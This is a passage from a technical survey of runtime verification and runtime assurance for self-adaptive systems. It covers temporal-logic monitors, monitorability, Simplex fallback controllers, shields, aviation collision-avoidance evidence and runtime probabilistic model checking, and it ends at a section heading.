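Runtime verification checks a system's observed execution against a formal property. Engineers write the property in a temporal logic, and a tool converts it into a monitor. The monitor reads the execution step by step and reports whether it satisfies the property, violates it or leaves it undecided. Because the check includes the order of events, it can detect a harmful sequence of individually acceptable actions, which an alert that compares one measurement with a threshold can't.

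### One execution instead of all of them

Runtime verification examines a single execution of the real system, whereas model checking covers every execution of a model. For most logics, checking a single execution is far easier, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Runtime verification also doesn't require a model, so engineers can monitor a service whose code they have never seen, including one that a self-adaptive system found at runtime.

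The result is also narrower. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that future executions may violate a property that the observed one satisfied. A violation is more informative, because one execution that violates a linear temporal logic property shows that not all executions satisfy it.

### Linear temporal logic

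Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a language for describing traces. A trace is the sequence of states in an execution, and each state determines which basic facts are true at that step, such as "sensor 3 is on". Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators for time:

| Formula | Read as | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
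| X p | next p | p holds at the following step |
| □ p | always p | p holds at this step and every later one |
| ◊ p | eventually p | p holds at this step or some later one |
| p U q | p until q | q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that |

Next and until are enough to define the other two. ◊ p is shorthand for "true U p", and □ p for ¬◊¬p, which means p never fails. p U q is false if q never happens, even if p holds forever.

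In LTL, the earlier property that the controller eventually carries out every plan it makes becomes □(PlanCreated → ◊ PlanExecuted). It no longer needs the letter A, because an LTL formula describes one trace at a time.

### Why a monitor needs three verdicts

LTL describes infinite traces, which suits controllers and servers that run indefinitely, but a monitor can check only a finite prefix. If a drone must eventually land (◊ landed) and is still flying, the prefix does not justify a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated", because the drone may land later or never land.

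Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts, in a version of the logic known as LTL₃. Let u be the prefix so far, σ an infinite continuation, and uσ the trace that consists of u followed by σ. The verdict on a formula φ is

- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every σ;
- false, if uσ violates φ for every σ;
- inconclusive, if uσ satisfies φ for some σ and violates it for others.

Here σ can be any sequence of states, including ones the system could never produce, because the monitor has no model to rule them out. A verdict of true or false is permanent because it holds for every possible future.

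A monitor can't simply evaluate the parts of a formula and combine the results. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) illustrate this in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* with the formula ◊ a ∨ ◊ ¬a. Before the monitor has observed any states, both halves are inconclusive, yet the whole formula is already true, because a must either hold or not hold in the first state. The formula ◊ b ∨ ◊ ¬c also has two inconclusive halves, but it is inconclusive as a whole.

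### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer and colleagues show how to generate a monitor for any LTL formula. They start from Büchi automata, which are state models that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton has some accepting states, and it accepts a trace if it can read the trace in a way that visits an accepting state infinitely often. The construction has six steps:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
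2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.
3. For every state of both automata, check whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. This is the emptiness check. Mark the states that pass.
4. Treat each automaton as a reader of finite prefixes, which accepts a prefix if it can be in a marked state afterwards.
5. Make both automata deterministic. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves for the same input, so the deterministic version has one state for each set of states that the original could be in.
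6. Combine the two into a single machine that runs them side by side (their product), give each of its states a verdict, and merge states that behave identically (minimisation).

The verdict is false if the automaton for φ can't be in a marked state, because then no continuation satisfies φ. The verdict is true if the automaton for ¬φ can't be in a marked state, because then no continuation violates φ. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. No deterministic monitor for the same formula has fewer states or can reach a correct verdict earlier.

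Size could be a problem because steps 2 and 5 can each increase the number of states exponentially. A formula of length n may therefore need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. For n = 5, that expression is about 4.3 billion. Kupferman and Vardi proved that for some formulas a doubly exponential size is unavoidable.

Bauer and colleagues found much smaller monitors in practice. They used the 97 usable LTL formulas in a collection of specifications that other researchers had gathered from real projects. For 54 of these, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula, and every monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata it came from. The other 43 formulas can't be monitored at all, for a reason explained below. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the small sizes are due to the particular formulas in the collection. For a formula with a very large monitor,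 they suggest carrying out step 5 during execution, so that the monitor stores only the set of states it is currently in, which saves memory but takes more computation at each step.

### No spawn until init

Bauer and colleagues illustrate the method with a known problem in the programming language C++. Before a program's main function starts, the program initialises certain objects in an undefined order. If it spawns a thread (a part that runs in parallel) during this phase, the thread may rely on a lock that doesn't exist yet. The property they monitor is

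¬spawn U init

which means that the program spawns no thread until initialisation has finished.

The automaton for this formula stays in its first state while no thread has started, and moves to an accepting state when init occurs. The automaton for the negation stays in its first state while init has not occurred, and moves to another state if spawn occurs without init. All four states pass the emptiness check. The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict:

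| Trace | Verdict after each step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| idle, init, spawn | inconclusive, true, true | After init, the automaton for the negation has no move left |
| idle, spawn, init | inconclusive, false, false | After spawn, the automaton for the formula has no move left |
| idle, idle, idle | inconclusive, inconclusive, inconclusive | Both automata are still in their first states |

If the program in the last row stayed idle forever, it would violate the formula, because "until" requires init to happen. The monitor would never report this, since init could always come at the next step.

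Some tools avoid automata by rewriting the formula after each state, which is called formula progression. For example, ¬spawn U init stays the same after an idle step, becomes true after init, and becomes false after a spawn without init. Amjad and colleagues prove that this gives the same verdicts as LTL₃ if the tool recognises every formula that has become trivially true or false. Checking for this at every step is slow. Faster simplification can delay a verdict, and the formula can sometimes grow exponentially.

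### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is good for a formula if every continuation satisfies the formula, and bad if none does. In the example, "idle, init" is good and "idle, spawn" is bad. "Idle, idle" is neither, but the next step could still make it good or bad. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation can make it good or bad. The monitor can stop after an ugly prefix because its verdict will stay inconclusive.

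For some properties, every prefix is ugly. One is the common requirement that the system eventually acknowledges every request:

□(request → ◊ ack)

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the formula that every request is eventually acknowledged. Any prefix of a trace can be followed by endless requests without an acknowledgement, which violates the formula, or by endless acknowledgements, which satisfy it. No prefix is therefore good (guaranteeing satisfaction) or bad (guaranteeing violation). The 43 formulas in the collection without a useful monitor have the same defect. So does the property that the controller eventually carries out every plan, although a model checker can verify it.

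Adding a deadline helps. Suppose the system must acknowledge each request within two steps:

□(request → (ack ∨ X ack ∨ XX ack))

If a request arrives at step 1 and there is no acknowledgement at steps 1, 2 or 3, the prefix is bad after step 3, because nothing later can repair it. Every violation now shows up in a finite prefix. The monitor still can't return true, because the system could still fail to acknowledge a later request. The vehicle's requirement R4 has a deadline of this kind, 2 seconds after a change in a sensor's rate.

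Expressing a deadline in seconds requires a logic with clocks, such as TLTL, to which Bauer and colleagues extend their method. The monitor must then detect that time has passed even if no new event arrives. Some timed properties could also require a monitor to store an unlimited number of recent events. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) does not address limited memory, but suggests that engineers can assume bounded variability, a limit on how many events occur in a given time.

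If the deadline is unknown, a monitor can estimate one from past behaviour. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) compares two seven-step traces. In the first, the system grants one request after two steps but leaves the next open for three steps, until the trace ends. In the second, it grants two requests after two steps each, and a third arrives just as the trace ends. LTL₃ gives "inconclusive" for both. The counting semantics compares the open request with the longest successful wait so far, and gives the verdict that the first trace presumably violates the property and the second presumably satisfies it. These verdicts are only predictions, and they are particularly uncertain just after a self-adaptive system changes its configuration, because the earlier response times came from the old one.

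### The classes of monitorability

There are several definitions of a monitorable property. Amjad and colleagues compare them and prove how they relate, with every proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. The table gives one example for each class, chosen so that it doesn't belong to any narrower class:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | Every trace has a good or bad prefix | X p |
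| Safety | Every trace that violates the property has a bad prefix | □ p |
| Guarantee, or co-safety | Every trace that satisfies the property has a good prefix | ◊ p |
| Obligation | A combination of safety and guarantee properties using "and" and "or" | ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □ p |
| BLS monitorable (after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) | No prefix is ugly | ◊ c ∨ □◊ a |
| Weakly monitorable | At least one prefix is good or bad | X b ∨ □◊ a |
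| Not monitorable | No prefix is good or bad | □(request → ◊ ack) |

A property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property. Every safety property and every guarantee property is an obligation, every obligation is BLS monitorable, and every BLS monitorable property is weakly monitorable.

The subformula □◊ a, which appears in two of the examples, means that a holds infinitely often, and no finite prefix can establish or refute that. For ◊ c ∨ □◊ a, a verdict always remains possible, because a single c would make the formula true. For X b ∨ □◊ a, a verdict is possible only if b holds in the second state, which makes the formula true. Otherwise only □◊ a is left, and the prefix is ugly. A monitor for this formula could therefore confirm it but never refute it.

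BLS monitorable properties stay BLS monitorable when engineers combine them with "and", "or" and "not", but weakly monitorable properties may not stay weakly monitorable. For example, X a ∨ □◊ b and X ¬a ∨ □◊ b are each weakly monitorable. Since a can't both hold and not hold in the second state, joining the two formulas with "and" is equivalent to requiring □◊ b, which can't be monitored.

A property's class also determines what a lack of alarms means. A safety property holds if its monitor stays inconclusive forever, so a long period without an alarm is at least consistent with the property holding. The same inference fails for ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □ p. Its monitor stays inconclusive forever both on a trace where p alone holds at every step, which satisfies the formula, and on a trace where q alone holds at every step, which violates it.

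The names are not standard. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), which applies these ideas to properties with clocks, uses "strongly monitorable" for what Amjad and colleagues call BLS monitorable. An engineer can avoid the terminology by generating the monitor and checking whether every state has a path to a verdict. But deciding whether a formula is monitorable is computationally hard in general, as Bollig explains in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026).

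All these classes are defined for a monitor that has no information about the system. Bollig also defines monitorability relative to a model, which can make more verdicts possible. Suppose a system idles for a while, then either succeeds or fails exactly once, and afterwards only idles. A monitor without this model can refute "the system never fails" but can't confirm it, whereas a monitor with the model can return true as soon as it observes the success. Relying on a model is risky for self-adaptive software, because if the model no longer matches the system, the monitor may give a permanent verdict that a later event contradicts.

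### Late alarms and unseen events

A monitor reports a violation as soon as it is certain, by which time it is too late to prevent it. If the underwater vehicle monitors R2, its limit of 120 joules per 10 metres, the alarm sounds after the sensors have exceeded the limit. Setting the alarm at 100 joules would leave time to act but also produce alarms on stretches that would have stayed below 120. Responding to a violation, for example by adopting a fallback configuration, is separate from detecting it.

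The monitor also depends on instrumentation, the code that records events and passes them on. It can't check anything that the instrumentation doesn't record. In the earlier example of the fishing net, a monitor that used the ordered speed, as the controller did, would have raised no alarm either. A reconfiguration can create a similar gap if a new component lacks the instrumentation of the old one. It can also change which requirements apply, and some logics support specifications that change with the configuration.

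Monitoring gives no direct evidence about executions that didn't happen. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* compares it with testing, which is also usually incomplete. Testers at least choose their inputs, whereas a monitor observes only the situations that arise. A system could run for a year without an alarm because the conditions that would make it fail never occurred.

For programs with parallel parts, a monitor's verdict can apply to more than the one execution it observed. If two actions are independent and one happened just before the other, they could also have happened in the opposite order. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, constructs monitors that give the same verdict for every order that the independence of the actions allows. However, the worst-case size of these monitors grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials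 as "until" operators are nested more deeply.

### Missing and unreliable observations

The methods described so far assume that the monitor receives every recorded event correctly and in order, which is often untrue in real systems. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and drones whose lost telemetry causes false readings, so that engineers have to adjust the monitors by hand.

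Permanent verdicts make errors from lost or reordered messages worse. Suppose the monitor for ¬spawn U init never receives the init message. When the program spawns a thread after init, as it should, the monitor returns false and never withdraws that verdict. If the program spawns a thread before init but the two messages arrive in reverse order, the monitor returns true and misses the violation. Some properties are immune to certain kinds of noise. Reordering messages doesn't affect the final verdict on ◊ landed, although losing the landed message would.

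Ferguson and colleagues developed a logic, EDMon, for working out which properties can withstand which kinds of noise. It covers four basic kinds: repeated, lost, swapped and corrupted observations. One operator expresses that a statement holds however noise has altered the observations so far, and another that it holds whatever happens next. Ferguson and colleagues prove that the two operators can be applied in either order. EDMon provides a common language for comparing definitions of monitorability under noise, but Ferguson and colleagues don't analyse how much computation it would require.

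Some events may also never be observable. In Bollig's solution, the monitor returns true only if the property holds in every execution of the model that is compatible with the observations, and false only if it holds in none of them. This works if a hidden fault eventually has a visible effect, but no monitor can distinguish faulty and healthy executions that look the same. Even when a visible effect is certain, it may take arbitrarily long to appear, so engineers who need a prompt alarm have to establish a limit on the delay. Bollig notes that adding exact times quickly makes reasoning about what an observer knows undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every case.

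### The cost of monitoring

A generated monitor does little work per event, since it only looks up its next state. Much of the overhead can come from collecting the events. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) describes monitoring for the desktop version of the Signal messaging app. Preparing a message for sending took an average of 2.76 milliseconds, and the instrumentation added 0.30 milliseconds, or about 11%. That delay is negligible for a person sending a message, but might not be for a controller that reacts many times a second.

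Overhead also grows with the number of monitors. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents a framework for monitoring AI agents and measures its overhead using monitors that return immediately without checking anything. A very simple agent program took 0.22 milliseconds by itself and 1.33 milliseconds with instrumentation and one monitor. In a separate test, at a point where the agent calls a tool, going from no monitors to eight added 0.87 milliseconds. The first monitor added the most, and the overhead then grew roughly in proportion to the number of monitors. Real monitors would also need time for their own calculations.

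*Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL* (2025) adds instrumentation that helps developers find the cause of a violation. Most of the measured overhead came from this instrumentation rather than from monitoring. A self-adaptive system may need some of this diagnostic information anyway, because its controller must identify what went wrong before it can choose a suitable change.

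Instrumentation can also affect the behaviour it is meant to observe. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) examines a related technique, which inserts counters into a program to record which parts of it have run. In one test with the database SQLite, the counters increased the running time by 147%, while for some other programs the overhead is close to zero. The counters can also make timing less predictable on multicore processors. If monitoring code had a similar effect, it could cause a system to miss the deadline that the monitor was checking. Engineers therefore need to measure the overhead on the actual system, and again for configurations that put a different load on the processor.

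## Falling back to a verified configuration

A monitor's alarm can come too late, so a system meant to prevent violations has to act while it still has a safe option. Engineers can verify one such option in advance, as they do with the underwater vehicle's zero speed, without verifying everything else the system might do. In safety-critical machines, they call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

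### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers for the same machine. ("Controller" here has its control-engineering meaning of software that steers, brakes or otherwise operates a machine, not the part of a self-adaptive system that decides on adaptations.) The high-performance controller is too complex to verify, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The safety controller is simple, conservative and verified. A verified decision module determines which controller operates the machine.

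The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a recoverable region, the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its safety limits indefinitely. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the boundary of this region as the condition for switching.

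If the machine starts inside the region and the decision module always switches before the machine leaves it, the high-performance controller can issue any command without causing a violation. Engineers can then retrain or replace that controller without repeating the safety verification. This is useful for self-adaptive software because one proof covers every configuration of the controller.

Suppose a delivery robot is moving towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second. Its safety controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the decision to switch. The robot travels 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres during the delay, if it doesn't speed up, and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. The switch must therefore happen at least 12 metres from the obstacle. At any speed v, the recoverable region consists of the distances d for which

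d ≥ 0.2v + v²/10

This gives 3.5 metres at 5 metres per second, and 44 metres at 20.

The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 10 metres per second may cover another metre before the next check, so the threshold at that speed becomes 13 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which engineers shrink the region according to how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts.

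Now suppose the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 4 m/s². It needs 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres to stop. If it switches at 12 metres, it hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 metres per second. The decision module and the safety controller both behave as verified, but the proof assumed stronger braking than the robot can achieve on a wet floor.

An adaptation can cause the same error. If the robot takes on a heavy load and brakes less sharply as a result, the old recoverable region no longer applies. The proof still holds after any change to the high-performance controller, but not after a change in how the machine responds to the safety controller. Engineers could assume a deceleration of 4 m/s² from the start, which would cover both floors, but the robot would then switch 2.5 metres too early on a dry one.

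### Computing the recoverable region

The robot's region follows from school physics. For more complicated machines, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that never rises while the safety controller is running, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the number is at most 1 when the controller takes over, it stays at most 1. The set of states where the number is at most 1 is therefore recoverable if every state in it satisfies the safety limits.

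In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a machine's position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1, and the safety controller sets the acceleration to −x − v. They use the function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under this controller, V changes at the rate −0.2x² − 2v², which is never positive. The states where V is at most 1 form an ellipse that lies inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. Hobbs and colleagues note that they could have used a larger region. The decision module would therefore sometimes interrupt the high-performance controller when recovery was still possible.

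Reachability analysis instead calculates which states the machine could enter if the safety controller took over. None of these states may break a safety limit, and the machine must end in one where it can remain, such as at rest. Engineers can check this before deployment for a whole region of starting states, or the system can check it during operation for its current state alone. Checking during operation is easier to adapt to change, since engineers only have to update the model's parameters, but the calculation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. To allow for uncertainty, the system can calculate a range of possible paths, such as all those with braking between 4 and 5 m/s².

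Checking recovery paths during operation also makes it possible to use a safety controller that has not been verified in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The controller proposes a recovery path, and the system continues only if the path passes the check. If a later proposal fails, the system follows the last path that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The check still depends on a correct model of the aircraft.

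### Enforcers and shields

Runtime enforcement applies the same principle to the actions of a program. An enforcer sits between the program and its surroundings. As Cassar (2018) explains in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, it can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. It can also combine the two to replace or delay an action.

Cassar lists two requirements for an enforcer. It must be sound, meaning that the resulting behaviour always satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that it leaves correct behaviour essentially unchanged. An enforcer that blocked every message a program sent would be sound for the property "never send a password unencrypted", but not transparent, because it would also block messages that satisfy the property.

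Suppression alone is enough for many safety properties. Cassar identifies a set of these properties for which a tool can generate the enforcer from a formula, and proves that these enforcers are sound and transparent. For the C++ rule in the last section, ¬spawn U init, an enforcer could block every attempt to start a thread before initialisation. But the formula also requires initialisation to happen, and blocking threads can't make it happen.

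Delaying actions makes it possible to enforce some properties beyond safety. Suppose a bank requires that every transfer eventually has a log entry. The enforcer can hold back each transfer until the program writes the entry. If the program never writes it, the enforcer never releases the transfer, so the property still holds. This works only if the program doesn't need the result of the transfer to write the entry. An enforcer also can't suppress events outside its control, such as a sensor failure.

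A shield is an enforcer for a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that a program has acquired through machine learning. It permits only actions after which the system can still keep a given safety property, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. Suppose the delivery robot uses a learned policy that decides once per second, and it is 26 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second:

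| Action for the next second | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 12 | 15 | 16.8 | Blocks it |
| Keep the same speed | 10 | 16 | 12 | Permits it |

The policy still controls the system with one option removed, whereas a Simplex system switches to a different controller. When the possible commands form a continuous range, a related method called active set invariance filtering selects the safe command closest to the policy's original command. This makes the intervention gradual instead of an abrupt switch to full braking, but it takes more computation.

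Developers can also use a shield during training, so that the policy does no damage while it learns. They can instead penalise unsafe behaviour in training, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safe behaviour in operation.

Shields enforce only safety properties, and only from states in which a safe action exists. They can't make the robot reach its destination, since a robot that never moves would always satisfy the shield. Gopinath (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a specification that contains only restrictions also allows a system that refuses every useful task.

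A shield with the wrong braking figure would fail just as the Simplex robot did. One remedy is L1-Simplex, whose safety controller estimates the model's error during operation and compensates for it. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes L1-Simplex as suitable when that error is bounded. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design for mobile robots by injecting faults. The design kept the robot safe and also protected against the errors of a controller trained by imitation. These results are encouraging for the faults they injected, but the proof would still not hold for an error outside the assumed bounds.

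### Evidence from aviation

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the high-performance controller is a human pilot, provides some of the strongest evidence from daily use. It compares the predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre with a digital terrain map. If waiting any longer would make a crash unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

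Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that tests ending in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.18%. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, which make up 75% of all F-16 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both organisations helped build the system, and counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, though there is little doubt when an unconscious pilot was in a steep dive.

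The Air Force has used similar protection with AI in control. The X-62A, a modified F-16 for testing flight software, has "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that engineers left this system, proven in the late 1990s, unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of another aircraft in eight flights. A parallel programme tested new rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by operators. Successful flights alone are weak evidence for the limits, because the AI may seldom have come near them.

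An analysis of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that neural networks first flew in July 2023, was less reassuring. An automatic cut-off disabled the network if speed or altitude went out of bounds, and caps limited the size of each command. Before that first flight, Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, examined what would happen if the network could do anything at any time. They found that the caps would not prevent unsafe combinations of commands, or a sequence of permitted commands that made the aircraft oscillate more and more. The team also couldn't test the cut-off without approaching the aircraft's real limits, because the thresholds were hard to change.

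### Systems that cannot stop

A delivery robot can brake and stand still. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so engineers may have it fall back to a path it can safely repeat, such as circling in clear airspace. Circling uses fuel, so the aeroplane also needs a way to land. A spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids other objects. For some machines, it is better to let a simpler verified controller, which Hobbs and colleagues call a reversionary controller, finish the job.

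Several fallbacks can work better than one. At 10 metres per second, the robot could start braking gently at 2 m/s² when it is 27 metres from an obstacle, and reserve full braking for the last 12 metres. This makes emergency stops rarer, although the robot slows down sooner. If the robot could also steer around obstacles, it could recover from some states in which braking alone would fail, so the high-performance controller would have more freedom. Jäger and colleagues' design switches between several verified controllers and constructs the recoverable region during operation to suit the situation.

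Adding more fallbacks can also create more conflicts between them. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. Some designs deal with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft avoids the ground but may cross the boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration greatly increases cost and development time.

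### False alarms and missing hazards

Users may turn off a fallback that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Auto GCAS therefore offers no protection during landing or aerial refuelling. The priorities would be different for lift doors, because reopening them unnecessarily does little harm.

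Auto GCAS also covers only the hazard it was built for. An AFRL specialist said it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it, but mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL developed a successor that handles both types of collision, but its introduction stalled because aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

Systematic hazard analysis, like that of Bowers and Thomas, can reveal such gaps earlier, though analysts still have to think of each hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of analysis to identify the limits that runtime assurance should enforce when a neural network flies an aircraft in formation.

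A fallback can fail even for a hazard that engineers have modelled if the decision module has the wrong information. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), and warn that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later decisions rely on. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 10 metres per second and its safety controller needs 12 metres to stop it. If a pedestrian is 10 metres away but the robot's vision software estimates 15, the decision module will leave the high-performance controller in charge, although the safety controller can no longer stop the robot in time.

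## Re-checking probabilistic models with live data and limited time

The underwater vehicle is safe at zero speed but makes no progress on its mission. To choose any other configuration, the controller needs current evidence that the configuration meets the requirements, many of which concern probabilities or averages. Probabilistic model checking computes these values from a Markov chain. Researchers have adapted it to run inside the MAPE loop, where the chain's probabilities come from live data and the check must finish before the controller has to act.

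### Writing and computing a probabilistic requirement

Suppose a system sends requests to an outside service. Each call fails with probability f. After a failure, the system tries again with probability c and otherwise abandons the request. The Markov chain for a request has four states: calling, failed, succeeded and abandoned. The operators want at least 96% of requests to eventually succeed.

Engineers usually write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to the temporal operators introduced earlier. This requirement becomes

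P≥0.96 [ ◊ succeeded ]

It holds if the paths that eventually reach "succeeded" have a total probability of at least 0.96. PCTL can also limit the number of steps, for example to ask how likely success is within two calls. An extension adds an operator, R, for expected totals such as the average cost of a request. CSL, a similar logic for continuous-time Markov chains, can express time requirements in seconds. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives the example that a server response takes more than 1 second with probability at most 0.02.

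Let s be the probability that a request succeeds. Either the call works, with probability 1 − f, or it fails and the system tries again, with probability fc, which puts the request back where it started. So s = (1 − f) + fcs, which gives

s = (1 − f) / (1 − fc)

With f = 0.1 and c = 0.8, s is 0.9 / 0.92, or 0.978, and the requirement holds. A larger model has one equation for each state, and model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve these equations together. Given enough time, which a controller seldom has, they can handle very large models. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than 10 billion states.

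### One pass through the cycle

The controller begins by estimating f. Most researchers use Bayesian updating, which combines a prior estimate with the new data, because dividing the number of failures by the number of calls works badly when there have been few calls. After a single failed call, that method would give an estimate of 100%. For a probability, the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(9, 1) is equivalent to having already seen 9 successes and 1 failure, so its mean success rate is 0.9.

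If the prior estimate is p₀ with the weight of n₀ observations, and k of n new calls succeed, the updated estimate is

p = (n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the service gets worse and only 78 of the next 100 calls succeed. The new estimate is (9 + 78) / (10 + 100) = 0.791, so f is now 0.209. For rates, such as a sensor's measurements per second, a Gamma distribution has the same role.

With f = 0.209, the formula gives s = 0.950, which is below the required 0.96, so the configuration no longer meets the requirement. (The break-even value of f is 0.172.) *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* distinguishes between violations that a controller detects and those it predicts. In its medical-assistance system, alarms can be triggered by an analysis or requested by patients. If a patient-requested alarm fails, the controller raises its estimate of the alarm service's failure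 rate. It may then find that the system violates the limit on failed alarms after an analysis, and it can switch services before any such alarm fails.

To plan a change, the controller repeats the calculation for other configurations. Suppose the current provider charges 1 cent per call, a competitor charges 1.3 cents, and the controller can raise c from 0.8 to 0.9. The average number of calls per request is 1 / (1 − fc).

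| Configuration | f | c | Success | Calls per request | Cents per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current provider | 0.209 | 0.8 | 0.950 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Current provider, more retries | 0.209 | 0.9 | 0.974 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Competitor | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.966 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| Competitor, more retries | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.983 | 1.16 | 1.50 |

The cheapest configuration that meets the requirement keeps the current provider and retries more often. The 0.15 estimate for the competitor is less reliable than the others because the system isn't sending the competitor any requests. That estimate has to come from the competitor's own claims, earlier use or occasional test calls.

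After making the change, the controller must also set c to 0.9 in the model to avoid model drift. Cheng and colleagues call this link, in which the model follows the running system, a descriptive causal connection.

Engineers still have to choose the prior, and a bad one distorts estimates until the data outweigh it. Experts often know how well a whole system performs but not the individual probabilities in a model of it. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, address this with a method called EPIK. One of their examples is a robot that positions itself, tries to pick a fruit and may start again if it fails. The experts know from 200 earlier missions that about 80% succeeded and that the average mission took 4.75 seconds. EPIK searches for distributions of the unknown probabilities that reproduce both figures.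 Using both helps because many combinations of positioning and picking errors would give a success rate of 80%. These distributions then serve as priors for an estimator that learns during operation.

### KAMI and QoSMOS

KAMI, short for "Keep Alive Models with Implementations", was an early system of this kind. Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues used it in *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (2009) to update a Markov chain of several web services working together, and to detect or predict violations from the updated chain. They evaluated it with numerical simulations.

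QoSMOS followed two years later. *Dynamic QoS Management and Optimisation in Service-Based Systems* (Mirandola and Tamburrelli, 2011) presents it as a framework for building systems that manage their own quality of service, meaning properties such as reliability, speed and cost. The paper reports tests in simulations and on a working implementation of a remote medical-assistance system.

Related projects used PRISM at runtime to manage power consumption and to allocate resources in data centres. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* reports that, in work up to 2012, the overhead was acceptable for small and medium-sized systems if engineers chose the level of detail carefully, but larger systems needed faster algorithms. Much of the later research has focused on making verification faster.

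### Computing a formula in advance

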